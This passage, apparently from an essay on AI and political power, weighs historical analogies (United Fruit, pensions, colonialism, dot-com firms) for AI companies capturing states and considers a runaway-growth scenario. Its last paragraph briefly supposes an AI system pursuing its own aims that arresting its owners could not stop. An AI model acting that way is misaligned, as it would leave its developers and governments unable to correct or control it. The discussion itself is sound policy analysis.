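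Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies, because politicians who want to win elections have reason to help people harmed by automation. He expects more damage in poorer countries with weak democratic institutions. Factories there may move back to rich countries once cheap labour no longer matters, and governments may have less money to help the unemployed.

Carvalho's own paper also contains evidence against his claim. Public pensions in the United States helped cut poverty among old people from 30 per cent to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and he thinks the government could not abolish them without a political crisis. Most recipients no longer work, but they still vote. So people can keep a good deal of political power after employers stop needing them, at least while most other people still have jobs. Nobody knows whether this would hold if almost everyone were in the pensioners'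 position. If it did not, a country could keep all its formal veto players but lose the public pressure that makes them act, such as the protests that helped bring down President Park in South Korea.

### Can fruit, oil and electronics companies tell us much about AI?

United Fruit's power in Guatemala came from its railway and docks, which other people's trade depended on. A government that needs Halden's software for most of its work would be in a similar position, although Halden could affect far more of what it does. The comparison still needs care. Unlike United Fruit's product, AI can do many kinds of mental work, including drafting laws and watching the opposition, and a firm can sell it all over the world at once.

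The possibility of a runaway lead is harder to answer. Hadshar discusses a firm that automates its own research and improves its AI so quickly that competitors cannot catch up. If it earned 1 per cent of the world's income and grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would earn more than the rest of the world combined after a little over 12 years. No company in the table ever grew like this, so their histories would be a poor guide. But no company today earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, and governments would have several years to respond. Hadshar also acknowledges that the improvement could stall or competitors could catch up.

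The comparison might also make AI firms look too strong. Unlike a plantation, a model can be copied by a thief, and a rival may be able to train a similar one. Carvalho notes that during the dot-com boom, investors expected enormous profits from companies such as Cisco, which supplied internet equipment. Platforms such as Google and Amazon benefited more. Similarly, the firm that captures a state might sell a finished payroll or policing system and buy the underlying model from another company.

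Carvalho cites colonialism as a precedent, because it destroyed many indigenous societies' ways of life and left people unable to use skills they had practised for generations. He uses it mainly to show how quickly human abilities can collapse. It is less helpful for predicting who would rule, because colonisers usually had an army and a government behind them, while AI firms still depend on governments for protection.

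All the companies in the table also had human owners and managers whom the state could imprison or strip of their property, and much of its power over the firms came from this. If an AI system began to pursue its own aims, arresting the firm's directors might not change what the system did, and a ruler could no longer control it with the methods that worked on Gusinsky or Jack Ma.
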